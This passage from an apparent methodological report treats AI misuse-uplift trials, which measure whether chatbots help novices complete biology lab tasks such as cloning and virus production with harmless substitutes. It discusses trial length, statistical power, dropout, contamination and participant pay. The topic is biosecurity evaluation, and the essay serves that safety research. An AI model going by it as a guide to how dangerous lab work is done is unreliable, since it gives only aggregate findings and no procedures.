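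Very few people completed all three core tasks, but the published averages allow a rough estimate of when they did. People in the control arm spent an average of 51.93 of the 53.01 days without having completed all three. The remaining 1.08 days per person add up to about 82 days across the arm's 76 people. Only the five who succeeded contributed to that total, so they must have finished around 16 days before the end, on average. The same calculation gives about 19 days for the four who succeeded in the AI arm.

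These averages don't suggest a rush of completions in the last few days, which there should have been if many people were about to succeed when the trial stopped. They are close to the 15 days that the three-step formula would give for the control arm, whereas a single step would give about 27. Nine people are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but their results give no reason to reject the three-step case.

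The AI arm received GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks of the trial left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The last part of the AI arm's curve therefore combines the effect of more time with any effect of these better models, though participants had done most of the work with older ones.

Between week 2 and week 8, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A trial that surveyed participants after a few days would have found AI users more enthusiastic than they were at the end of the eight weeks.

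### The wrong pieces of DNA

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined why cloning was the only task on which the AI arm had a lower success rate. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, where a chatbot should be most useful.

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the right fragments. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which made it look as though most of them had lacked the practical skill. But many had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt:

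| AI arm, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people who had a workable approach, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% based on the original count. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique came from wrong decisions made before the lab work began, and incorrect advice from the AI systems may have contributed to those decisions.

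The 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole arm, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory, and those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. But it can be used to estimate roughly what better advice could have achieved. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right fragments and method, and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The AI arm's success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm, a ratio of about 1.75. That would have been a substantial uplift, though still far below the 85.5% the researchers had planned for.

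### More weeks or better models?

More people would probably have completed the core tasks in a longer trial. In the three-step formula, doubling the time has the same effect as doubling everyone's speed, so a 16-week trial would have raised the control arm's success rate from 6.6% to about 28% and largely removed the floor effect. The 28% estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that everyone who hasn't finished is making progress.

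Whether participants were making progress seems to have depended on the task. Half the control arm took more than 45 of the 53 days to succeed at cell culture or never succeeded. Cell culture is the prerequisite for virus production, so extra weeks would have given the slower participants a real chance at producing virus. More of these participants were in the control arm, so the extra time might have helped that arm more.

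In cloning, by contrast, 31 people in the AI arm were still using the wrong fragments or the wrong method in their last recorded attempt. Lack of feedback doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because participants could send samples for DNA sequencing daily and got results within 24 hours. Some had given up and others had run out of time. Extra weeks could directly help only those who had run out of time, but Rodriguez and colleagues combine the two groups. Someone who keeps getting the same wrong answer from an AI system may not get much further in 16 weeks than in eight.

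Better models would address that problem more directly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable for cloning, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, which novices would still have to follow in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

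Most likely, eight more weeks would mainly have made the estimate of uplift more precise, while better models would have increased the uplift itself. The two changes could also reinforce each other if better models can explain why attempts fail.

Rodriguez and colleagues analysed this choice only for the AI arm, so it isn't clear whether people without AI chose the wrong fragments just as often. If they did, the AI systems merely failed to help with the choice. If the control group chose correctly more often, bad advice from the AI systems may have offset real help elsewhere in the task. The control group also kept notebooks, so researchers could check this without running another trial.

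## Choosing the length and structure of a trial

Hong and colleagues saw far fewer successes than they had planned for, and later calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the AI system doubled the odds of success.

Designers can reduce this risk by first describing the campaign, then finding the stage where AI could matter most, and then running a pilot to learn how long unaided people need for that stage, all before setting the trial's time limit and structure.

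### From a campaign to a stage

The description of the imagined attacker needs to cover the same things as the earlier descriptions of real campaigns, especially person-hours and starting skill. For example, "a beginner who works alone for ten hours a week over two years" tells a designer that the attacker has about 1,000 hours, whereas "a terrorist" specifies neither time nor skill. The description should also say what counts as success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that one imagined attacker might need only a working result, while another might need a certain amount of a product, and a trial would have to score these differently.

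Few trials can cover all 1,000 hours, so the next step is to choose which stage to test. Suppose a campaign has four stages, and an unaided beginner's chances of completing them are 80%, 60%, 50% and 5%. The chance of completing all four is 1.2%. An AI system that guaranteed success at the easiest stage would raise this to only 1.5%, but one that raised the chance at the hardest stage from 5% to 15% would triple it to 3.6%. The hardest stage is therefore usually the one to test, unless there is good reason to think AI can't help with it.

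The right length for a trial depends partly on what the AI system would contribute at that stage. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks whether AI gives people information they lack, speeds up work they could do anyway, or suggests approaches they wouldn't have considered. A short trial tends to overstate the uplift if AI only speeds up the work, and can miss it if AI supplies something people can't get otherwise. In both cases, the time limit should be close to the time a real attacker would spend. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Finding information and planning can be tested in a day at a desk, but a test of recovery has to leave participants enough time to fail and try again.

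A trial that tests only one stage of an attack, or one way of completing it, doesn't show whether AI helps with the others. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one path doesn't rule it out on paths nobody studied.

### Finding out how long people need

The pilot should use the same kind of people as the trial. At Los Alamos, a laboratory technician checked the task with the materials provided before any volunteer tried it. This is a sensible way to check that the task is possible, but it can't show how long a beginner would need. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants. Agents could find badly written tasks and unintended shortcuts cheaply, but they can't show how long a beginner would need either.

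Small pilots can badly misestimate the success rate. If 6.6% of people can complete a task in the time allowed, as in Hong and colleagues' control arm, a pilot with ten people has about a 14% chance of producing two or more successes. With two successes, the estimated rate would be 20%, about three times the true rate. Larger pilots take a lot of participant time, since 20 people working for 160 hours each would use 3,200 person-hours.

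Piloting the steps separately takes fewer resources, but the designer then has to combine the results. Hong and colleagues expected control-arm success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. If success at each task were unrelated to success at the others, 13% of the control arm would be expected to complete all three. The researchers assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, which raised the forecast to 18.8%. That assumption was reasonable, and the forecast failed mainly because the expected success rates for cloning and virus production were far too high.

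The first weeks of the trial can serve as a further pilot. Researchers can count the successes in both arms together and extend the trial if there are fewer than expected. They must not look at the arms separately when deciding this, because they might then stop when chance has made the gap between them unusually large.

A trial's time limit should be no longer than the time attackers would spend on the same work in a real campaign. If they would spend at most 200 hours on a stage, a 500-hour trial of that stage would include help that came too late for them. Below that maximum, the choice of time limit depends largely on the budget.

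### Two ways to spend 6,000 hours

Suppose a designer can pay for about 6,000 person-hours. That would cover 600 people working 10 hours each or 38 people working 160 hours each (6,080 hours in total), with half the participants in each arm in either trial. The invented cases from the section on time limits show what each trial could detect.

The table gives the expected difference in success rates in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. A result is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. For a trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

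| Invented case | | 600 people for 10 hours | 38 people for 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, twice as fast | Expected successes (control, AI) | 5.9, 11.8 | 5.2, 9.0 |
| | Expected difference | 1.4 standard errors | 1.3 standard errors |
| Three steps, each twice as fast | Expected successes (control, AI) | 0.05, 0.34 | 4.1, 11.8 |
| | Expected difference | Too few successes to estimate | 2.8 standard errors |
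| More people succeed, but slowly | Expected successes (control, AI) | 9.9, 11.4 | 1.9, 6.1 |
| | Expected difference | 0.3 standard errors | 1.7 standard errors |

In the one-step case, the two trials perform nearly equally well because a breakthrough can come in any hour. The trial with 600 people working 10 hours each produces about 18 successes, and the trial with 38 people working 160 hours each produces about 14. Each has only a 25–30% chance of a significant result, which is too low. Reaching 80% would take four to five times as many participant-hours.

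Practical details favour the long trial slightly. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training. If those hours counted toward the same budget of hours, the short trial could include only about 430 people, with an expected difference of 1.2 standard errors, and the long one 37, with an expected difference of 1.3. Some people in the long trial would also succeed early, and if they stopped work then, the 38 people would use only about 4,850 of their 6,080 hours.

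In the three-step case, the short trial would produce 0.4 successes in total on average, and nobody would succeed about two times in three. The long trial has nearly an 80% chance of a significant result. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and the long trial would meet it slightly less than half the time. These approximations are rough for arms of 19 people.

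Making the trial even longer wouldn't help. With the same budget, the expected difference in the three-step case is about 1.5 standard errors at 40 hours, 2.5 at 100, 2.7 at 200 and 2.1 at 300. Beyond a certain point, each extra hour reduces the number of participants the budget can cover while the control arm is catching up. The best limit is around 160 hours, roughly half the average time an unaided person needs. By then, about a fifth of the control arm has finished.

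Aiming for a control success rate of around 20% leaves room for improvement and gives some protection if the task turns out harder than expected. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* instead recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, which avoids a ceiling effect but risks a floor effect.

More participants can therefore make up for fewer hours when success can come at any time, but not when it requires several steps in sequence. Before choosing a design, a designer should calculate the expected number of successes in each arm for every case the pilot hasn't ruled out. The 600-person trial could waste the whole budget if the task turns out to have three steps, while the long trial loses very little if it has only one.

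Two trials can be equally precise and still measure uplift at different time limits, and neither result would apply to an attacker who had 1,000 hours.

### Ways to structure the hours

**One long trial** lets participants' early mistakes affect their later work, as they would in a real campaign. It can also show whether people learn from failure and whether they give up. Its main weakness is that few people may reach the later stages. In the first attempts at Los Alamos, four of the five people without AI got through the first day's work, but only one of those four got through the second. Only that person and three people with AI attempted the third day's work, and all four succeeded, so the trial could hardly have detected any uplift on that day.

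**Separate trials of single stages** avoid this and can run at the same time, each with its own limit. They also let researchers spend most of the budget on the stage where AI might matter most. But their results are hard to combine, because multiplying the success rates assumes that people who succeed at one stage are no better than average at the next. In Hong and colleagues' control arm, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If the two had been unrelated, about 2% would have succeeded at both. Those people would also have completed the third core task, cell culture, because virus production required it. In fact, 6.6% completed all three, because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. The numbers are small, but skill very likely carries over from one task to another.

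**Supplying the earlier work** lets some participants start at a later stage. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Hong and colleagues partly did this, so participants who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production. But everyone had to pass the warm-up task before starting anything else. So many people failed it at first that the researchers introduced an easier standard on the second day, and they let anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 move on.

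Researchers should choose at random who starts at a later step. If they supply the completed earlier steps only to people who have failed them, the late starters will be weaker than average, and more of them will probably come from the control arm. Suppose the designer with 6,000 hours divides 600 people equally among the three steps, supplies the completed earlier steps, and gives everyone 10 hours. The expected difference is then about 1.8 standard errors for each step and 3.1 for the three combined, which is slightly better than in the 38-person trial of the whole task. But people who start at the third step haven't had the practice that the first two would have given them, so it would be useful to have a few people work through the whole sequence for comparison.

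**Randomly assigned time limits** show how much people pace themselves to a deadline, which a single trial's success curve can't show. They are also expensive. If half the participants get each limit, the margin of error for the change in uplift between the limits is roughly twice the margin for the overall uplift, so measuring the change as precisely as the overall uplift would take about four times as many people. Random limits make the most sense for short desk tasks, where the extra people cost less.

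**Part-time work over weeks** suits tasks with a lot of waiting. For example, cells can grow overnight without anyone being paid to watch them. Hong and colleagues held one session each morning and another each afternoon, so two groups could share a laboratory. Part-time work is also realistic for attackers who have jobs. However, 160 hours of work takes four weeks at full time but 16 weeks at ten hours a week, and most of the problems with long trials get worse as the trial takes more calendar time.

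**Running until a set number of successes** protects against a bad pilot, because the trial continues if people are slower than expected. Medical researchers often plan trials this way, since precision depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. If AI doubles the success rate at every moment, as in the one-step case, a trial needs about 65 successes across both arms for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues had nine on their main outcome. However, nobody knows in advance what such a trial will cost or when it will end, and it may never end if most people can never succeed. It therefore needs a maximum length, and researchers must count successes in both arms together.

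*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* offers a different rule for the size of the AI arm, based on how likely an attacker is to give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm should have about 100 people, which is meant to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But if each of 100 people has a 1% chance of success, the chance of seeing even one success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 people. A hundred people who each try once also aren't equivalent to one person who tries a hundred times, because that person would learn along the way.

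**Milestones and interim answers** can be added to any of these structures, and they are usually the easiest improvement to make. In the three-step case, 600 people are far too few to detect a difference in completion of the whole task, but counting those who complete the first step gives an expected difference of 3.1 standard errors. This first-step result is weak evidence about the whole task if AI helps less on later steps.

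At least one milestone should be early enough for about half the control arm to reach it, to avoid the problem Hong and colleagues had with late milestones. Each milestone should be based on a measurement rather than an observer's opinion. It should also lie on every reasonable route to the goal, or participants who take a different route will appear to have made no progress. Researchers should usually not tell participants the milestones, because a list of them also outlines how to do the task.

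For a task with several steps, a modest budget is probably best spent testing participants on the hardest stage with the earlier steps already completed for them, recording milestones, and having a smaller group attempt the full sequence. A single long trial is easier to justify when mistakes at one stage often don't show up until a later one.

### What goes wrong in long trials

Paskov and colleagues collected the most detailed account of these problems. They approached 53 researchers and, in July and August 2025, interviewed the 16 who agreed. They identified nine problems and nine groups of solutions. Shen Zhou Hong, the first author of the eight-week laboratory trial, also co-authored the interview study, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The solutions are recommendations from experienced researchers, and the study didn't test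 whether they work.

#### Unequal dropout

Long trials give participants more time to drop out, which distorts the result most when more people leave one arm than the other. Suppose each arm starts with 100 people, and 10 leave the AI arm and 25 leave the control arm. Of those who stay, 45 succeed with AI and 30 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points if researchers count every dropout as a failure and 10 points if they exclude dropouts. If all the control dropouts would have succeeded and all the AI dropouts would have failed, AI would have reduced the success rate by 10 points. If the reverse were true, the uplift would be 25 points.

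Researchers can detect uneven dropout by comparing attendance between the arms every week and recording how far each participant had got before leaving. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving more weight to the remaining participants who most resemble those who left, which works only if the researchers recorded whatever made people leave. Publishing the results under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing participants is less elegant, but it shows readers how much the findings depend on them.

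It is better to prevent dropout, which researchers can do by paying bonuses for staying or by holding the first few sessions before they assign anyone to an arm. With early sessions, people who would quit in the first week leave before they can unbalance the arms. The remaining participants are more persistent than the original group, which may be an advantage in a trial about persistent attackers.

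#### Practice outside hours

Hong and colleagues did not allow participants to study at night, although real attackers can. If every participant had broken this rule by reading for an hour after each of the 39 sessions, the results would have reflected 195 hours of effort instead of 156, an increase of a quarter. Device logs don't record what people read at home, so the only sign may be a participant who arrives able to do something they couldn't do the day before.

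Banning outside study keeps the hours comparable but removes something that real attackers do, and AI might make home study much more productive. The alternative is to allow outside study in both arms, lend people devices that record their use, and block AI on the control arm's devices. Study time would then count towards each person's hours. Allowing study seems better when the campaign is long and the task involves a lot of reading. A ban probably matters less for practical laboratory skills, which people can't practise at home.

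#### AI models replaced midway

An AI system can change during a trial without anyone announcing it. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. This is the only one of the nine problems that they class as specific to language models. Researchers can watch for such changes by giving the model the same test questions every week.

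To keep the model from changing during a trial, researchers usually arrange for the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends. The result then applies to a known system, though real attackers would switch to a better model when one came out. If researchers allow upgrades, everyone in the AI arm should get them on the same day. When participants start in different weeks, researchers should assign them to arms separately within each starting group, so that both arms have the same mix of early and late starters.

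A model upgrade during a trial may matter less than expected, because participants don't always use the new model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it.

#### Shared answers and forbidden AI

Participants who see each other for weeks will talk, and if the AI arm's discoveries reach the control arm, the measured uplift shrinks. Warning signs of such sharing include identical mistakes and several successes in quick succession among people who know each other. Answers can also come from outside the trial. A few participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one question set early.

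Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate rooms and blocked messaging. Other researchers have suggested separate schedules or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. If people can't avoid sharing, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends assigning groups of people who interact, such as whole classes, to the same arm. This reduces precision because people in a class tend to get similar results. If a tenth of the variation in results is between classes, 150 people in classes of ten provide about as much information as 79 people assigned individually.

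People in the control arm may also use AI secretly. One interviewee expected this to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug. If a fifth of the control arm had the full benefit of AI, a true uplift of 20 percentage points would appear as 16. Blocking websites and restricting laptops can help, as can letting people admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI occasionally.

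Some interviewees recommended removing people who break the rules. This is risky because the people who cheat may be the most determined or the most stuck, and removing them unbalances the arms, as dropout does. Hong and colleagues took the safer approach of keeping the four rule-breakers in their main analysis and checking that leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

#### Results out of date on publication

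Hong and colleagues' trial ended on 22 August 2025, and their paper is dated 18 February 2026. Some of the models were already a few months old when the trial began. Paskov and colleagues note that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion, and that even the question may change in that time.

Unlike a written test, a trial needs new participants each time researchers evaluate a new model. Researchers also can't simply compare a new AI arm with the old control arm, because people's skills and the internet change over time. They can keep the laboratory, tasks and scoring ready, and repeat only the stage that decided the earlier result, with a small new control arm. If a trial is still running, they can also add an arm for the new model.

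*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then using those points to build a test for new models. The test would be quick and cheap to run. It would show whether a model's advice had improved, but not whether beginners could follow it, so it would be most useful for deciding when another trial is needed.

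#### Cost

Long trials need staff and space for months. To save money, researchers may recruit too few people and then treat an uncertain result, with a wide confidence interval, as evidence of safety. Interviewees suggested that several organizations could build shared sets of tasks to spread the cost of development and piloting. Researchers can also get more information from the same hours by supplying earlier work and recording milestones.

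The Los Alamos researchers go further and argue that formal significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the studies will usually be small. They prefer a detailed record of what people did and where they went wrong. Such a record is valuable, and a trial with five people per arm can't support much else. But whether to release a model usually depends on how large the uplift is, and a description of ten people can't establish that. A trial too small to estimate the uplift would be better presented as a pilot.

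#### Teaching dangerous skills

A successful long trial leaves some participants more capable than before. This problem doesn't show in the data, unlike the others, so researchers have to assess it before they start. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* puts safety first among its criteria for a task. The materials must stay harmless even if participants make mistakes or combine them in ways the instructions don't mention. Hong and colleagues used harmless substitutes that were unrelated to one another and consulted an advisory board on the risks of publishing.

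A trial that uses harmless materials can still teach participants dangerous skills. The risk is small if the trial teaches what any university course would teach, and larger if the skill is rare or the trial covers many stages. Testing each stage in a separate trial reduces the risk, because no participant learns the whole sequence. For rare skills, researchers could recruit people who are already trained and test whether AI makes them faster, although this wouldn't measure uplift for beginners.

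Publishing the task can also be hazardous. For reports on AI models, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving out sensitive details, giving them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and including a statement from that body. This would also work for a long trial, as long as the public version still gives the time limit, the hours people worked and the number who left each arm.

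## Paying participants

Real attackers work towards a goal they chose, while most people in an uplift trial work because researchers pay them. The form and amount of that pay affect who signs up, how hard they try and how tempted they are to break the rules.

### What each form of pay rewards

Hourly pay rewards attendance, so someone who spends an afternoon staring at a failed experiment earns as much as someone who spends it finding out what went wrong. It also attracts people with free time who want a steady income, whether or not the task interests them.

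*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* treats hourly pay without a bonus as a safeguard, because the in-person staff who answered most of the written questions had "little to no incentive to cheat". That is probably right, but they also had little financial reason to spend a second hour on a hard question.

A bonus for attending until the end attracts reliable people and may keep some who would otherwise leave when the work goes badly. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which most likely means finishing the study, not succeeding at the tasks. Attendance was very high, but effort still varied. Over the eight weeks, AI use in the AI arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person (tokens are the fragments of text AI companies count to measure use).

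A bonus for success rewards the result that the trial measures. It attracts people who expect to succeed, who in a trial for beginners may include some with a reason to hide their experience. It also does little to motivate people who think they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose researchers offer $2,000 for completing a task, and 6.6% of people succeed, the rate in Hong and colleagues' control arm. A typical participant who could double that chance by working much harder would raise their expected bonus by $132, or about 85 cents for each of the 156 hours.

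The same bonus can also motivate the two arms differently. If extra effort would raise a person's chance of success by 5 percentage points without AI and by 20 points with it, a $2,000 bonus makes that effort worth $100 in the control arm and $400 in the AI arm. Participants in the AI arm would probably work harder, and the measured uplift would include the effect of that extra work. This effect is partly realistic, because real attackers might also work harder if AI made success look closer, but its size would depend on a bonus that the researchers chose.

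Prizes for the best participants attract competitive people and discourage participants from sharing answers, since helping a rival could cost them money. However, anyone who falls behind early has little reason to continue. Each arm also needs its own prizes, or the control participants will know they are competing against people with a better tool.

### Why low effort can push uplift either way

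The percentages in this table are invented. They show the result of a trial whose participants make little effort, and two possible results if the same people tried hard.

| Effort | Success without AI | Success with AI | Success ratio | Success difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 20 points |
| High, if AI replaces effort | 25% | 35% | 1.4 | 10 points |
| High, if AI rewards effort | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 35 points |

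AI replaces effort when it does work a determined person would have done anyway, such as searching through dozens of web pages. Trying harder then helps people in the control arm a lot, but it helps those in the AI arm much less because the AI has already given them most of what the extra work would produce. A low-effort trial would show twice the difference between the arms that a trial with determined participants would.

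AI may help a determined user far more than a half-hearted one if getting useful help takes work, such as describing a problem carefully, checking the answer and asking the next question. In that case, the low-effort trial would miss nearly half of the difference AI makes.

The ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's is lower with high effort in both cases, even though the difference between the two rates falls in one case and rises in the other. If 25% of the control arm succeeds, more than 75% of the AI arm would have to succeed for the ratio to exceed 3.

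If only the control participants lose motivation, the trial might compare the 10% in the first row with the 35% in the second. The difference would be 25 percentage points, which is larger than the uplift at either level of effort.

### What experiments on pay have found

Paying people more for good results often doesn't improve their average performance. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that compared performance under no, low or high rewards for good results. The most common finding was no effect on average performance, although higher rewards often made results less varied. Introducing a reward tended to matter more than raising an existing one. The review was informal and mostly covered studies Camerer and Hogarth already knew of, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any count based on it.

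Rewards helped most when the task was easy but dull, or when attention alone was enough to do well. They helped little when people lacked the necessary skill. Collins, in *Incentives*, describes a more recent experiment in which large rewards made people spend about 40% longer on their answers. The experimenters concluded that on some problems people lacked problem-solving skill, not effort. A success bonus is therefore unlikely to prevent a floor effect in a trial if participants don't know what to do.

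One experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review suggests how AI might replace effort. Participants had to either recall 28 checks that accountants make on a company's records or pick them out of a longer list. Some participants received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each correct item and could win a further $5. Performance pay raised the average number recalled from 9.8 to 12.0, but the number recognized only from 15.8 to 16.3. An AI system often turns the first kind of task into the second, because the user has to recognize a good answer instead of producing one. If the comparison holds, extra effort would help the control arm more than the AI arm.

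Effort can also make people reject good advice. In another experiment from the review, participants predicted which students had won honours, using a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those who were not paid for accuracy mostly followed the formula and were right 66% of the time. Those who were paid 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time. The difference is small, but people with a reason to try hard might overrule an AI system in the same way. Whether this would reduce uplift depends on how often the system is right.

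A very small reward may be worse than none. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that people offered a small amount for each correct answer did worse than people offered nothing extra. In the main experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test similar to an IQ test. All of them received 60 Israeli shekels for taking part. They were split into four groups of 40, which were offered an extra 0, 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. The 0.1-shekel reward could therefore add at most 5 shekels.

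Among the groups offered a reward, higher rewards led to better results. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that offering money for results makes people treat the task as a commercial exchange and then judge a tiny payment not worth the effort. Researchers could easily make the mistake of offering too little. In a second part of the study, 53 students acted as employers who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer somebody else gave, and could pass on a tenth of it to that person as a reward. The vast majority wrongly thought that offering this reward would work better than offering none.

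Pay affected scores considerably in that experiment, but scores also varied widely within each group. According to a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median participant answered 24 questions correctly at 0.1 shekels and 37 at 1 shekel. Within the 1-shekel group, the best and worst scores differed by up to 34 correct answers. Researchers running a trial with ten people in each arm could easily mistake a difference in ability for an effect of pay.

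The closest evidence on pay in AI trials comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which had people answer multiple-choice questions alone and with a chatbot. In a first pilot, 100 people received $5 for a task that took about 25 minutes, with no reward for correct answers. A second pilot, with 60 people, added a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $1.30. On the mathematics questions used in both pilots, average accuracy was only 3 percentage points higher with the bonus, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer.

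The 3-point gain combines answers people gave alone with answers they gave using AI, so it doesn't show how the bonus changed uplift. If both kinds of answer improved equally, uplift stayed the same. Chang and colleagues also ran the pilots one after the other without randomly assigning people to them, so some of the gain could reflect differences between the two groups. Still, the result doesn't suggest that small bonuses matter much for short questions. It also doesn't fit the idea that tiny rewards always backfire, perhaps because people on a paid-research website already see the work as commercial.

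Most studies of how people make decisions with AI don't test whether pay affects the results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 of these studies, all using paid online workers. Fifty-two offered a bonus, usually for performance, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Researchers generally chose the amounts by rule of thumb. The few studies that varied rewards had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that higher stakes didn't change how much people trusted it.

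Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tasks, and it's unclear whether pay matters more or less over weeks. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate that, in an auction experiment, one session of practice improved people's bidding about as much as multiplying their pay by ten. That suggests poorly motivated people may do fairly well in a long trial because they get more practice. But Camerer and Hogarth also point out that useful skills build up over days or years, and that rewards surely affect whether people put in that time, which an experiment lasting an hour or two can't show.

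### When pay decides who takes part

Pay must also be high enough that people will risk being assigned to work without AI. METR's two trials with experienced programmers show how hard it is becoming to persuade them. In both, programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The first trial, in early 2025, paid $150 an hour and covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a programmer who took part. In that trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer. The second began in August 2025 and paid $50 an hour.

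METR's (2026) update on the second trial covers 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

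The trial was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. A growing share of programmers stayed out because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks of that kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 47 hours with AI and 65 without, so AI saves 28% of the time. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

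Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Like uneven dropout, this could make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR attributes these problems mainly to higher expectations of AI, but thinks the pay cut probably contributed. Because both changed between the trials, we can't tell from the results how much difference paying $150 an hour would have made. Researchers who want to compare successive trials should keep the pay the same, or at least change it for only a random half of the participants.

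Misuse trials avoid one of METR's problems because researchers choose the task, so participants can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most. But people can still refuse to join. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who wouldn't accept random assignment, as this kind of trial must. That may have mattered little in 2025, when equal numbers in each arm met the attendance rule. If the most enthusiastic AI users now refuse to spend eight weeks without AI, a new trial would lose the people who may be most skilled at using it. Researchers should count these refusals and ask why people refused.

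METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Shorter experiments can't work for a trial about long campaigns, and higher pay is expensive. For 150 people working 156 hours each, raising pay from $25 to $75 an hour would cost another $1.17 million.

### What success bonuses can cost

A bonus for success gives people in the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. This would shrink the measured uplift, but the trial could still be more accurate than one with low effort. Suppose a bonus produces the high effort in the invented table, and a fifth of the control arm secretly gets the full benefit of AI. The measured difference would be 8 points instead of the true 10 if AI replaces effort, and 28 instead of 35 if AI rewards effort. A low-effort trial without cheating would find 20 in both cases, which is further from the truth. So the risk of cheating isn't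 enough to rule out a bonus, although the case for one would be weaker if there were more cheating or if the bonus barely raised effort.

Chang and colleagues repeatedly made participants acknowledge that they wouldn't use outside tools, and warned that breaking the rule could affect their pay. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to a correct one after using the study's chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's. That is good evidence that people were using the assigned chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they had secretly used another one when they were supposed to work alone. The small overall rise in accuracy is better evidence against widespread cheating.

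In laboratory trials, a participant could also hand in another person's sample. Hong and colleagues gave participants secret identification codes for submitting samples, mainly to keep staff from knowing who was in which arm. These codes wouldn't stop a participant from submitting a friend's sample and splitting the bonus. Researchers could compare each winning sample with the participant's notebook and ask some winners to repeat a step.

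Guessing is a bigger problem in written tests. If a correct answer earns money and a wrong one costs nothing, everyone should guess. One study in Kaur and colleagues' review paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. A guess then makes money on average only if its chance of being right is above about 29%, so random guessing would lose a little on a question with four options but still gain on one with two. Penalties may also lead cautious people to leave out answers they probably know.

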